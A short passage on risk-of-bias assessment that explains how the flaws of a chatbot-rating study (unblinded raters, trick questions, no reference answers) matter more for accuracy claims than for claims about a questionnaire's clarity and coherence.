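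The risk-of-bias rating also depends on what a study claims. Participants in the SHS study used at least three of the chatbots on the companies' own websites, so they knew whose answers they were rating. They also asked trick questions, and there were no reference answers. An assessor should rate the study as having a high risk of bias if someone cites it as evidence of how accurate chatbots are. Müller and colleagues claim only that the questionnaire is clear and its items fit together, and most of these features matter much less for that claim.
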